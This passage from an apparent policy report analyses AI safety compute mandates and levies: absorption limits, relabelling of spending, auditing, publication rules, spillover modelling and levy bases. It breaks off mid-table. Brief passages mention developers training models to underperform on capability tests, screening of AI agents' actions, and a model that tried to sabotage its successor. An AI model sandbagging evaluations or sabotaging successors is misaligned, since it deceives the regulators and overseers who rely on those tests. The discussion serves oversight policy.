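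He also found that government money crowds out private research, because firms without public funding must pay the higher wages too. A safety mandate could crowd out work at nonprofits, universities and government testing offices in the same way. If developers meet a quota by hiring staff from these organizations, independent work shrinks even as reported safety spending rises.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found more hopeful results over a longer period. They examined significant postwar changes in research funding for five US federal agencies and found that more money for non-defence research increased innovation and, in the long run, business productivity. The two findings are compatible if higher pay eventually draws more people into research or if the research is valuable enough to justify its higher cost. But Gan's whole dangerous period lasts 18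 months, which is shorter than a doctorate, so developers may not have the decades over which such returns appear.

A compute mandate avoids part of the wage problem, because a developer can move chips between projects without bidding for staff. Developers would still need people to design the experiments and judge the results, though AI may reduce that need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If those systems can do useful safety research, developers could turn compute into research with fewer people. They would then have to trust AI systems to help establish whether AI systems are safe, and people would still have to check the work.

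### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of basic biological research, doubled between 1998 and 2003. A coalition in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The Bush administration completed the doubling, then kept the budget roughly flat, before adjusting for inflation.

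Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the surge in funding and the slowdown after it caused substantial problems for researchers. Scientists submit more proposals when an agency offers more and larger grants. They also submit more in the short run when it cuts the number of grants, because each proposal is less likely to succeed, and this overwhelms the reviewers. The extra money also didn't fix long-standing problems that discourage young people from entering scientific careers.

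Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that governments choose a target ratio of research spending to GDP and approach it smoothly. They also suggest providing bridge funding to support research teams through sudden budget changes, and favoring younger researchers when proposals are equally good, because younger people have more years to use what they learn.

A budget that doubles in five years grows about 15% a year. If the imaginary developer's compute spending grows as fast as Anthropic's recently did, a constant 5% mandate raises its required safety work from $1 billion to $4 billion within a year. If the legislature also raises the share to 25%, the requirement reaches $20 billion.

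The comparison is limited because university laboratories depend on grants and train students over many years, while a developer can move experienced engineers from capability research to safety within weeks. Much of the developer's extra spending would also go to chips rather than new careers. Still, a twentyfold increase in a year would leave little time to find good projects, and a developer with a quota to fill would be tempted to fund weak ones. If it paid a fee instead, the money might pile up in a fund that had no better projects to support.

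A government can relieve the shortage by training people as well as by paying for research. Romer (2001) poses this choice in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, suggests that policies which help people become researchers may work most directly. A safety mandate could count doctoral funding and fellowships towards the required amount, although the results would come too late if the dangerous period began within a year or two.

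### Fixed, rising or triggered by capability

A legislature can fix the share, raise it on a timetable, or change it when AI systems reach a measured level of capability. The table shows one rule of each kind for the developer with a $20 billion compute bill, assuming the bill doubles every six months. The fixed share is Gan's 14.8%. The scheduled share rises steadily from 5% to 25% over 18 months. The capability rule is Gan's two-stage version, in which the share drops from 25.8% to 5% just after month 12. The figures are annual rates of spending on safety compute.

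| Rule | Start | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 14.8% | $3.0bn | $11.8bn | $13.3bn | $23.7bn |
| Rising from 5% to 25% | $1.0bn | $14.7bn | $17.5bn | $40.0bn |
| 25.8%, then 5% after the milestone | $5.2bn | $20.6bn | $4.5bn | $8.0bn |

A fixed share is the easiest to write into law and to plan around. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by choosing a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of the 13 versions of the safety technology he tested, safety compute did not also advance capabilities, and the chosen share led to a probability of catastrophe within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest that any constant share on his grid could reach. In the other three, the gap reached 5.9 points with the 11.5% limit on lost service. A constant share also gives up the benefit of early work, about 6.7 points in his baseline.

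Raising the required share over time gives developers time to hire and regulators time to learn which projects are useful before much money depends on their judgment. The AI Futures Project's path from about 5% to 25% follows this reasoning. If compute grows rapidly, however, spending on safety compute rises fortyfold in 18 months. Most of that compute would also arrive near the end, when less of the danger is left to reduce. A timetable should therefore account for growth in the developer's total compute, perhaps by raising the share only when that growth is slow.

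Gan's declining rule has the opposite problem. Its safety compute falls by more than three-quarters in a month, a far sharper reversal than the NIH went through. His model treats this drop as harmless because it assumes that knowledge does not disappear when researchers leave and that the danger ends when the period does. If either assumption is wrong, cutting safety work just as AI systems become most capable could be a serious mistake. Reducing the compute in smaller steps would avoid the sudden drop and, in Gan's model, lower risk slightly more than a single switch.

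A strong argument for a capability trigger is that the danger depends on what AI systems can do, and nobody knows when they will be able to do it. If progress stalls, a developer does not have to pay for precautions against systems that don't exist, and if it speeds up, the higher share takes effect sooner. But the trigger depends on a test that the developer can influence. The developer could postpone the test, train the model to perform badly on it or stop just below the threshold. A regulator would therefore need its own access to unreleased models and more than one measure of capability.

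It would also be better to trigger the first increase at a low threshold, well before AI reaches the capabilities that cause the most concern. In Gan's model, the last 70% of the capability gains take only about six months, so a law that waited for clear evidence and then gave developers a year's notice would take effect after those gains had happened.

The case for early safety work and the evidence on absorption are compatible if spending builds up before the dangerous period. A legislature could require a modest share now, so that developers hire researchers and learn which experiments work, and announce in advance how much the share would rise after each capability threshold. It could also let developers carry part of one year's obligation into the next when they cannot spend the money well. This would work like the bridge funding that Freeman and Van Reenen recommend, but it would need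 a short time limit so that developers could not postpone their safety work indefinitely.

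## What counts as safety work, and how can a regulator check it?

A developer can meet a spending mandate by doing more safety work or by relabelling existing work as safety work. Relabelling takes little more than paperwork, so a mandate needs a definition of safety work that someone outside the company can check.

The definition must specify how closely qualifying work has to relate to the developer's own models. IFP's proposed incentives would encourage research that makes models safer or prepares society for their failures. Under that approach, a grant for detecting new disease outbreaks might count. Such a grant has the advantage of not speeding up AI, but if such grants counted, a developer could meet its whole duty without studying the systems it sells.

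### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

Suppose a developer spends $50 million of chip time training a coding model to check its own work and admit when it has failed. This improves safety because users become less likely to rely on broken code. The model also completes more tasks, so it sells better and is more useful for building its successor. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability in this way, and expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart because the developer knows far more about the work.

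A regulator could judge the run by its purpose, but only the researchers know what they set out to do. Judging it by its effect on risk means waiting for an effect that may be impossible to measure. A stricter regulator might ask about additionality, which is how much of the reported activity would not have happened without the law. The run may not count at all under that standard, because a company that sells a coding model would probably have paid for it anyway.

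As Sastry and colleagues say, outsiders can measure and verify how much compute a company uses, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. But these records don't reliably show whether the compute went to safety work, because a training run meant to make a model honest looks much like one meant to make it faster. Developers also may not keep the records an auditor would want. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute as a whole. An auditor who asked how much went to safety in a year might therefore have to reconstruct the figure from job names and researchers' memories.

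The figure also depends on how the company counts mixed work. Anthropic's 6% leaves out work that served safety and capability equally. If such work took up another 8% of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the figure to 10%, and counting all of it would raise it to 14%. A company could defend any of these figures. Anthropic chose the strictest method when no law tied payments to the figure, but a developer with a quota to fill would have good reason to choose the most generous one.

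There is also too much work for people to inspect. According to Soni, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screens every action they take and made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month, so software can review work on this scale. But deciding whether to block an action is probably easier than deciding what kind of research it is for.

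Outsiders who see only publications have even less to go on. The forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to estimate, from titles alone, how likely each of the companies' research outputs was to concern safety. It then rounded each estimate to yes or no, so a title with a 51% chance counted as much as one with a 99% chance. The post cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. Even a perfect count of safety papers would be a poor measure of compute, because one paper may need a laptop and another thousands of chips.

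### Which work is easiest to relabel?

Safety work varies in how closely it resembles what a developer does anyway. The table sorts four common types. Its ratings are judgments about the nature of the work, not measurements.

| Safety work | Ordinary work that resembles it | Ease of relabelling | Likely capability spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Debugging, studies of efficiency | Low | Low to moderate |
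| Red-teaming | Routine product testing | Moderate | Moderate if the developer trains on the results |
| Security | Protection of trade secrets, office IT | High in dollars, low in compute | Low |
| Training models to follow instructions | Most of the training that turns a raw model into a product | High | High |

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Few product teams do anything similar, so a developer would find it hard to pass off much existing work as interpretability. The findings may still help engineers build more efficient models. When safety work improves what AI systems can do, the improvement is called capability spillover. Because of spillover, even an honest developer may advance capabilities with its safety compute.

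Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. It leaves a record of the attacks and the responses, which helps an auditor, but a developer could include its routine product tests in the red-teaming spending it reports. Some red-teaming also measures the skills that capability researchers want to improve. For example, a test of whether a model can automate AI research gives them a target to train towards.

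If the mandate counts dollars, a developer can easily relabel ordinary security spending as safety spending. It already pays for guards, secure logins and protected networks to keep its trade secrets, and it could report all of that as protecting the model from theft. A safety compute floor closes most of this loophole, because these measures use few AI chips.

Instruction training is the hardest of the four to police. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it to answer questions, follow directions and refuse dangerous requests. A single training run can teach all three, and it also makes the model useful enough to sell. A broad definition of alignment training could therefore cover much of a developer's product work, and instruction training uses enough compute to fill a large part of a quota.

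### How much do firms relabel?

China's InnoCom programme offers evidence from ordinary research and development (R&D). It gives a lower corporate tax rate to firms that report enough R&D relative to their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used confidential tax records to estimate how much of the reported R&D was real.

Before 2008, a firm that spent more than 5% of its revenue on R&D could pay tax at 15% instead of the usual 33%. A 2008 reform cut the usual rate to 25% and made the threshold depend on a firm's size: 6% for firms with sales under 50 million yuan, 4% for sales between 50 million and 200 million, and 3% for larger firms. The lower rate applies to all of a firm's profit, so a small change in reported R&D can make a large difference to its tax bill.

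A firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and R&D of 25 million, or 2.5% of sales, would be 5 million yuan short of the 3% threshold. If it relabelled 5 million yuan of office costs as research, its profit would stay the same and its tax would fall from 25 million yuan to 15 million.

Chinese accounting rules made it easy to relabel other administrative expenses as R&D, because they place R&D within that wider category. The tax authorities hold invoices from firms' suppliers, which limit how much spending a firm can invent but do little to stop it from moving a real expense into the wrong category. Chen and colleagues found that many firms reported R&D just above the thresholds, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same points. They found no sign that firms relabelled other kinds of cost or moved sales between years.

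In 2011 the programme increased reported R&D by 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of firms' decisions to the tax data and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average.

Under a new mandate, relabelling the same share of the total would remove a larger share of the increase. The imaginary developer from the earlier sections must do $1 billion of safety work and already does $400 million. If 24.2% of the $1 billion, or $242 million, were other work relabelled as safety work, the developer would add about $358 million of real safety work instead of $600 million. The mandate would lose 40% of its intended effect.

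The Chinese figure does not predict how much AI developers would relabel. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than R&D is from office expenses, which suggests that AI developers could relabel more. But a frontier mandate would cover only a few companies, and a regulator could inspect each of them far more closely than China could inspect its manufacturers.

Chen and colleagues also compare InnoCom's thresholds with an ordinary tax credit that rewards every unit of R&D. The credit works better if relabelling is difficult. If relabelling is easy, a threshold may work better, because fewer firms apply and the government can inspect each one more thoroughly. InnoCom applicants had to pass a special audit, and after 2008 national science, finance and tax officials jointly certified them, replacing local science officials. Having fewer applicants matters less for frontier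 AI, where there are few firms to inspect under any rule.

Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling only because they had figures for the neighbouring category, which shrank as R&D grew. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern, but it would need accounts of all compute, not just a total for safety. These should divide compute into safety, capability research, product training and customer service, and start before the mandate takes effect. If safety compute jumped to the required share while product training fell by the same amount, auditors would know to check whether training had been relabelled as safety. The match wouldn't prove relabelling, though, since a developer that really moved chips from product training to safety would report the same figures.

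### A list of qualifying activities

The simplest test is whether the work is on a list in the statute. If the list includes alignment training, the $50 million run counts in full, and the developer knows this before starting the run. The regulator needs to check only that the run took place and fits the description.

However, such a check depends entirely on how the qualifying work is described. InnoCom required firms to earn 60% of their sales from high-tech products, but Chen and colleagues report that firms could easily influence which products qualified. A rule restricting the programme to favoured industries was so broad and vague that it excluded few firms. Firms could interpret "alignment" and "robustness" just as loosely.

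A narrow list, such as one limited to interpretability and red-teaming, would exclude most instruction training, but it would also exclude new methods that its drafters had never heard of. Researchers with a quota to fill would have a reason to keep using familiar methods after better ones appeared. Letting a regulator revise the list every few months would help, but it would also give developers a chance to lobby over each revision.

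### Auditors who classify workloads

A government could send auditors into the company to decide what each large run was for, instead of relying on a list. The auditors might require researchers to record a purpose before a run begins, interview them afterwards, and check whether the results were used in a commercial model. They might count $20 million of the $50 million run as safety work and the rest as product development. Another team could reasonably choose $10 million or $35 million.

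Auditors need far more access than ordinary inspectors do. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor measurements such as how the company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project also suggests relying on whistleblowers and AI auditors. A company can protect its secrets by wiping an AI auditor's memory after the inspection. Sastry and colleagues list privacy-preserving workload monitoring as a possible tool, since closer monitoring can leak sensitive commercial information.

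Private access recently allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to assess how quickly Anthropic was developing AI. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview Anthropic's researchers. METR concluded that the pace had about doubled in a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). But Anthropic removed a lot of information from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that the omissions made METR's work harder to check.

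An audit of safety compute would face the same trade-off, so the public would have to trust auditors whose evidence it couldn't see. The audit would also be harder than METR's task, because auditors would have to judge the purpose of each computing job, while METR judged the speed of progress. METR was invited, but auditors enforcing a mandate would need a legal right to enter. Otherwise, a developer could stop inviting them when it disliked their findings.

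Better measurements could make the auditors' judgments less subjective. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that existing data on automated research are mainly capability benchmarks, which may not show its wider effects. They propose metrics for the extent of automation and its consequences, since automation could speed up capabilities more than safety. If auditors could measure progress in both, they would depend less on what researchers declared beforehand.

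### Payment for verified results

A regulator could give credit for what the work achieved, whatever its purpose. Suppose the coding model falsely claimed success on 10% of failed tasks before the $50 million run and on 5% afterwards. The developer would earn the credit that the law assigned to that improvement, regardless of what the run cost. It would gain nothing by relabelling a run that had no effect on safety as safety work.

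This test needs a result that is measurable and hard to fake. A developer could train its model to do well on a known test without making it more honest elsewhere, so the regulator would need secret tests and would have to replace them often. The law must also set a price for each improvement. Gan's model measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces danger, not by the number of papers or completed tests, but no existing instrument can measure that reduction in a real company.

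The AI Futures Project's proposed risk ceiling applies a similar idea to a whole company. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each developer's operations, and the government might, for example, limit it to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A developer could stay below the ceiling by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. Neither step would earn much credit under a safety compute floor, although either might improve safety more than another large experiment would.

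The group sees serious weaknesses in this approach, because companies would press the assessors to understate the risks and developers would have little reason to pay for research whose benefits were years away. Giving credit for results would also discourage long-term research, since it favors work with a quick, testable effect, such as making a model harder to trick. Exploratory research often fails, so developers would tend to avoid it if they received credit only for successes.

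### The publication rule

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that makes a developer publish everything it does with its safety compute. Auditors check that the developer used the required amount and published the work, but they don't have to decide whether each experiment was for safety. The $50 million run would count in full if the developer told its rivals how it had trained the model.

Suppose a capability experiment produces an improvement worth $30 million to a developer that keeps it secret. If the developer publishes the method, rivals can copy it, and the improvement may bring in only $5 million. The developer would do better to run the experiment on compute that isn't subject to the publication rule and use its safety compute for work that loses less value when rivals read it. Publication also lets outsiders spot a company that openly uses its safety compute to build a better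 product.

Requiring publication reduces the private gain from capability work but may not remove it. The developer has to use the safety compute anyway, so the cost of the chips no longer deters it from doing capability work. If publishing a capability result is still worth $5 million to the developer and publishing a safety result is worth $1 million, it has a reason to choose capability. A published method might also work best with the developer's own secret data or model design. Delaying publication could also be valuable, because six months is a long lead in AI. A statute would need a short publication deadline, which the proposal doesn't set.

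By default, the rule requires the developer to publish the results of every job and all of the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers can ask independent auditors, who can see the complete records, for permission to withhold more. The auditors must make sure that any capability progress becomes public, so they still have to recognize it, but only in the parts that a developer wants to withhold.

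Some safety work is dangerous to publish. A red-teaming report may contain instructions for getting a model to help with an attack, and a security team can't safely describe a weakness before fixing it. A developer could ask to withhold the details, but if the rule relied on many such exceptions, the regulator would in effect be auditing the work. It might be simpler not to count this work toward the spending minimum and to require it separately.

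Foreign rivals could read the publications too. The AI Futures Project would support publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but is more hesitant about the United States doing so alone, which is one reason it limits the domestic rule to safety compute. How much publication would help foreign companies depends on how much of the research they would have stolen anyway.

The most serious objection remains that researchers may keep the company's latest production methods out of work they have to publish. They would then meet the floor with honest safety research on a model that nobody planned to use. Allowing more secrecy would let them study the real system but would also make capability work easier to hide, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how much secrecy to allow.

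### How spillover changes what a floor achieves

Gan's model can put rough numbers on these problems. In the versions with spillover, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute would. If x is the share of compute in capability research and s is the share in safety, research runs at this multiple of its original speed for any given model and stock of chips:

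√[(x + 0.2s) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)].

The denominator is calculated from the starting shares of 50% and 5%, so the formula gives 1 before the law changes anything. The table applies the formula to a floor that raises the reported safety share from 5% to 10%. The end date is when the dangerous period ends, and without the floor that period lasts 18 months.

| What the extra five points do | Speed of safety learning | End date if customers give up the compute | End date if capability research gives it up |
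|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research without spillover | 21% faster | Unchanged | 0.6 months later |
| Safety research with spillover | 21% faster | 0.1 months earlier | 0.5 months later |
| Capability research labelled as safety | Unchanged | 0.5 months earlier | Unchanged |

Spillover on this scale barely weakens the floor, but relabelling capability research as safety work can defeat it. If the developer only renames research it was already doing, nothing changes. If it also takes compute from customers and uses it for relabelled capability research, dangerous systems arrive sooner than they would without the law. A regulator should therefore worry much more about false labels than about real safety research that also improves capabilities.

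Spillover matters more when the floor is large. Under the AI Futures Project's full plan, a spillover of a fifth cuts the estimated delay from about 15 months to ten, and a spillover of one half cuts it to less than seven. At one half, the 25% of compute spent on safety would contribute more to capability progress than the 5% officially left for capability research.

Spillover also accounts for nearly all of what Gan's regulator loses by committing to a constant safety share in advance. In his main case that share is 14.5%. If spillover then appears, the probability of catastrophe is 58.7%, compared with about 53% if the regulator had known. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could have taken more of their compute for safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. Knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced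 the regulator's worst error. This assumes that the regulator counts faster progress as a benefit to customers. A regulator who wanted to slow AI down would have no such benefit to offset the extra lost service.

Irrelevance could reduce the benefit of safety research more than spillover does. In the model, a safety share of 14.5% lowers the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points from its level at full speed if safety knowledge keeps its protective value. The reduction is 16 points if the knowledge keeps its value but has spillover, and about 10 points if knowledge from the start of the period loses half its value by the end. Gan's variant with this loss of value concerns knowledge that becomes outdated as models improve, so it is only a rough guide to research on the wrong kind of model. Still, it suggests that a publication rule could do more harm by driving researchers away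 from current systems than good by eliminating a modest spillover.

Besides inspecting labels, regulators can look for the effects of false ones. The AI Futures Project recommends tracking the capabilities of unreleased models and adjusting the required shares if progress is faster than expected. A developer might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could often expose this by training the models further on the relevant tasks and reviewing the developer's research for signs of it. Tracking capabilities would work best under a large floor, where misuse could bring the end of the dangerous period forward by many months. Under a 10% floor, the effect shown in the table is about half a month, which a regulator probably could not distinguish from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

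## What should a compute levy be charged on?

A compute levy could be 5% of the price of each chip, 5% of a developer's cloud bill, or a fixed charge for each calculation. Each base reaches different firms, and firms can avoid each one in a different way. Faivre and Cen suggest that officials must be able to verify the base from records and that, if the government wants to change behaviour, taxpayers must be able to reduce it. A levy for AI safety should also reach the compute that developers use for their own research, because that research produces more capable systems.

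The table compares seven bases. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip.

| Levy base | Who measures it | Who pays | What it discourages | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip sellers and customs officials | Chip buyers | Buying new chips | Buying early or abroad, keeping old chips |
| Installed chips | Owners, with inspections | Chip owners | Holding chips, even idle ones | Moving chips abroad, under-reporting |
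| Chip-hours | Cloud providers and owners, from usage logs | Chip users | Running chips for any purpose | Foreign clouds, faster chips |
| Training FLOP | Developers, from training logs | Developers | Large training runs | Splitting runs, moving work outside training |
| Electricity | Utilities, from meters | Data-centre operators | Using power | More efficient chips, unmetered power on site |
| Compute spending | Accountants, from invoices | Developers | Buying or renting compute | Owning chips, low prices between affiliates |
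| Tokens sold | Model providers, from bills | Providers or customers | Using models | Running models in-house, foreign providers |

### Chips bought and chips owned

A levy on chip sales would be the easiest to collect, because a few companies sell most AI chips and already record each sale. The buyer of a $30,000 chip would pay a 5% levy once, or $1,500, whether they run the chip constantly for five years or never use it. The levy would not cover chips sold before it began. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. A long notice period would also give developers time to stock up.

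Much of the money would come from firms that are not frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to things like recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models, and AI for images or biology. A finance ministry might welcome the broad base. But a legislature that wanted to charge only frontier developers would have to refund everyone else, which would be hard to do because chip sellers often don't know who will end up using the chips.

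An annual charge on installed chips would cover the existing stock, which a sales levy misses. It would need a register of owners and a way to compare different chips. Under a flat charge per chip, a company could replace 90,000 old chips with 30,000 new ones that are each three times as powerful, cutting its bill by two-thirds without giving up any compute. Officials could prevent this by counting each chip in H100 equivalents.

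### Rented compute and owned compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. A sales tax on cloud computing would therefore charge OpenAI and Anthropic but miss the chips that Google and Meta run for themselves. Faivre and Cen point out that it would also encourage large firms to build their own data centres. They suggest that a levy could cover internal use too, but only as a fixed charge per unit of compute, since a company doesn't pay itself a market price.

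A tax authority could estimate the market price of compute that a developer gets from its parent company. Suppose a developer uses a billion chip-hours a year on its parent's chips, and outside customers pay $2 an hour for the same kind of chip. At the market price, the base is $2 billion and a 5% levy comes to $100 million. If the authority accepted an internal price of $1, the levy would fall to $50 million. The law should therefore value owned compute at the price outside customers pay. For custom chips that nobody rents out, officials would have to find a comparable chip.

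A fixed charge per chip-hour avoids having to set a price. Cloud providers already record how much compute their customers use, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*. Companies that run their own chips would have to keep similar logs. The charge would still need to be higher for faster chips.

A levy on compute spending and a levy per chip-hour differ most when compute is scarce. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in xAI's data centres, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. A 5% levy on that spending would cost up to $750 million. If a third of the price were a scarcity premium, up to $250 million of the levy would reflect the shortage rather than the amount of computing. A charge per chip-hour would not change with the market price.

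### Training runs

A levy on training FLOP comes closest to charging for the creation of powerful models. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 150,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of that speed, or about 4 × 10²⁶ at 30%. An auditor who had only counted the chips and the days could not tell which total was right, and so would need the training logs.

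The levy also depends on what counts as training. A developer can use an existing model to write practice problems and solutions, then train a new model on them. The first step looks like ordinary use, even if it takes as much compute as the second. A levy on only the second step would encourage developers to move more of the work into the first. A levy on all chip-hours would avoid this, but it would charge the same rate for answering customers' questions as for building a more dangerous system.

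### Electricity and tokens

Utilities already measure electricity, so a levy on it would be cheap to administer. But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, so even a substantial tax on it may be small relative to spending on compute. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Running at full power for a year, that capacity would use about 16.6 billion kilowatt-hours. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy describes a House bill with a rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the tax would be $166 million, or about 1% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. The true share would be smaller, because OpenAI had less capacity for most of that year.

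Electricity use also grows more slowly than compute. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so it needed about a quarter less electricity for each unit of compute. A levy on electricity would reward that saving, which is useful if the aim is to protect the grid but does little to fund safety research in proportion to the growth of AI.

Tokens have the opposite weakness, because they measure customers' use of AI but miss most of the compute used to develop it. A developer sells no tokens from a model it uses only for its own research. By Gan's figures, a token levy could have missed nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. This matters less for a tax meant to help displaced workers, such as the tax on tokens or revenue in the House bill that Osmonbekov (2026) describes.

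Tokens are also hard to define. Models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies by language. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asks how officials would identify one token. Irwin and colleagues would avoid some of this difficulty by taxing the customer's bill, so a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens is 10 cents regardless of the token count. They would tax only final use and exempt sales to other businesses.

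The bill still depends on a count that customers can't check. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers audit the count from the outside. If that failed, the provider would charge a rate based on average token use, and if that failed too, auditors would look inside the system. They judge, without measuring it, that a token tax is less risky for innovation than a FLOP tax. But a token tax avoids charging for research, so it is a poor choice for a government that worries mainly about research.

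Total compute spending, with owned chips valued at market prices, is probably the best base for a levy that pays for safety work. It grows with the industry, covers research as well as sales, and can be calculated from records that most companies already keep. Training FLOP is a better base if the aim is to slow the largest training runs, but developers could avoid that levy more easily.

### Two revenue examples

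Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. A 1% levy on all of it would raise about $7.25 billion. Capital spending includes land, buildings and warehouses, so a levy on AI chips alone would raise less. But other companies build data centres too, and Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

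OpenAI and Anthropic would pay little of this levy directly because they mostly rent their compute, though they might pay some of it through higher rents. The receipts would also depend on construction rather than on how much AI companies use the finished data centres. If the four firms stopped building for a year, they would owe almost nothing, even though millions of their chips would still be running.

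A levy of $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP would raise much less than the 1% levy on capital spending. A developer would owe $50 million on a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If five developers each completed two such runs a year, they would pay a total of $500 million. It would take 145 runs of this size to match the levy on capital spending.

### When compute gets cheaper

The 150,000 chips in the earlier example run for 360 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $720 million, and a $50 million levy adds about 7%. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rental prices fall at the same rate, the same run would cost $554 million a year later and $328 million after three years. The levy would still be $50 million, so it would add 9% after one year and 15% after three.

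A charge that starts out modest can therefore become heavy without any vote to raise it. It can also get lighter if compute prices rise. The price of a GPU hour rose by about 30% in 2026 as demand outran supply. At that higher price, the run would cost $936 million and the levy would be just over 5% of that. A fixed charge per token has the same problem, which is one of the objections to token taxes in The AI Daily Brief's newsletter.

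Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training grows more efficient. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given level of capability, the levy on building that model falls from $50 million to $25 million, although the model is no less dangerous. Over time, a fixed charge per FLOP could therefore amount to more per dollar of compute but less for a given gain in capability.

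A legislature could adjust the charge every year to keep it at, say, 7% of the market price of compute. The charge would then work much like a percentage levy on spending, which needs no adjustment. Adjusting it for capability would require a reliable measure of how much progress each FLOP produces, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute that measure.

### Thresholds

A threshold spares small developers, but its effect depends on whether the levy applies to the whole training run or only to the part above the threshold. Suppose a law charges $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP once a run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. If the levy applies to the whole run, a developer owes nothing for a run of 0.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $10.1 million for a run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the two models may be almost identical.

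A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $10.5 million and could avoid all of it by making the run about 5% smaller. Many developers would probably stop just short of the threshold. The Chinese firms that Chen and colleagues studied responded to a similar jump in their tax bills by reporting just enough research to qualify for the lower rate. If the levy applied only to compute above the threshold, the same developer would owe $500,000 and would have little reason to shrink the run.

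Developers could also split training into stages. A company might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, declare it finished, and then train it further with another 6 × 10²⁵, so that neither stage reaches the threshold. The law could prevent this by adding up all the compute used on a model and subtracting any already charged for. The total here is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the developer would owe $2 million on the excess over the threshold. The law would also need to combine the compute of companies under common ownership, since Faivre and Cen warn that firms may divide themselves to avoid a tax on AI companies.

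The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $144 million. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, it would cost about $39 million after five years, and many more companies could afford to cross the threshold. Better methods would also allow developers just below it to build more capable models. Raising the threshold would exempt smaller companies from the levy, but it would also exempt more dangerous models.

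### Would dearer compute make AI safer?

A levy makes compute more expensive for safety research as well as capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win a prize. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a loss on everyone. Compute used for safety makes a disaster less likely, but better performance can make a system harder to keep safe.

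Let S be the compute that a developer spends on safety and P the compute that it spends on performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

k × Sᵃ / Pᵇ,

where k is a constant, a measures how quickly safety improves with safety compute, and b measures how quickly performance compute undermines it. In the paper's notation, a is α and b is θβ. The β is how quickly performance grows with compute, and θ is how much each gain in performance sets safety back.

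Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2ᵃ⁻ᵇ. If b is larger than a, this number is below 1, so more compute makes a disaster more likely. The table shows what happens when two identical developers, each starting with a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster, halve both kinds of spending. An outcome is safe only if both developers avoid a disaster.

| Values | Change in each developer's odds | Chance that one developer avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
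|---|---|---|---|
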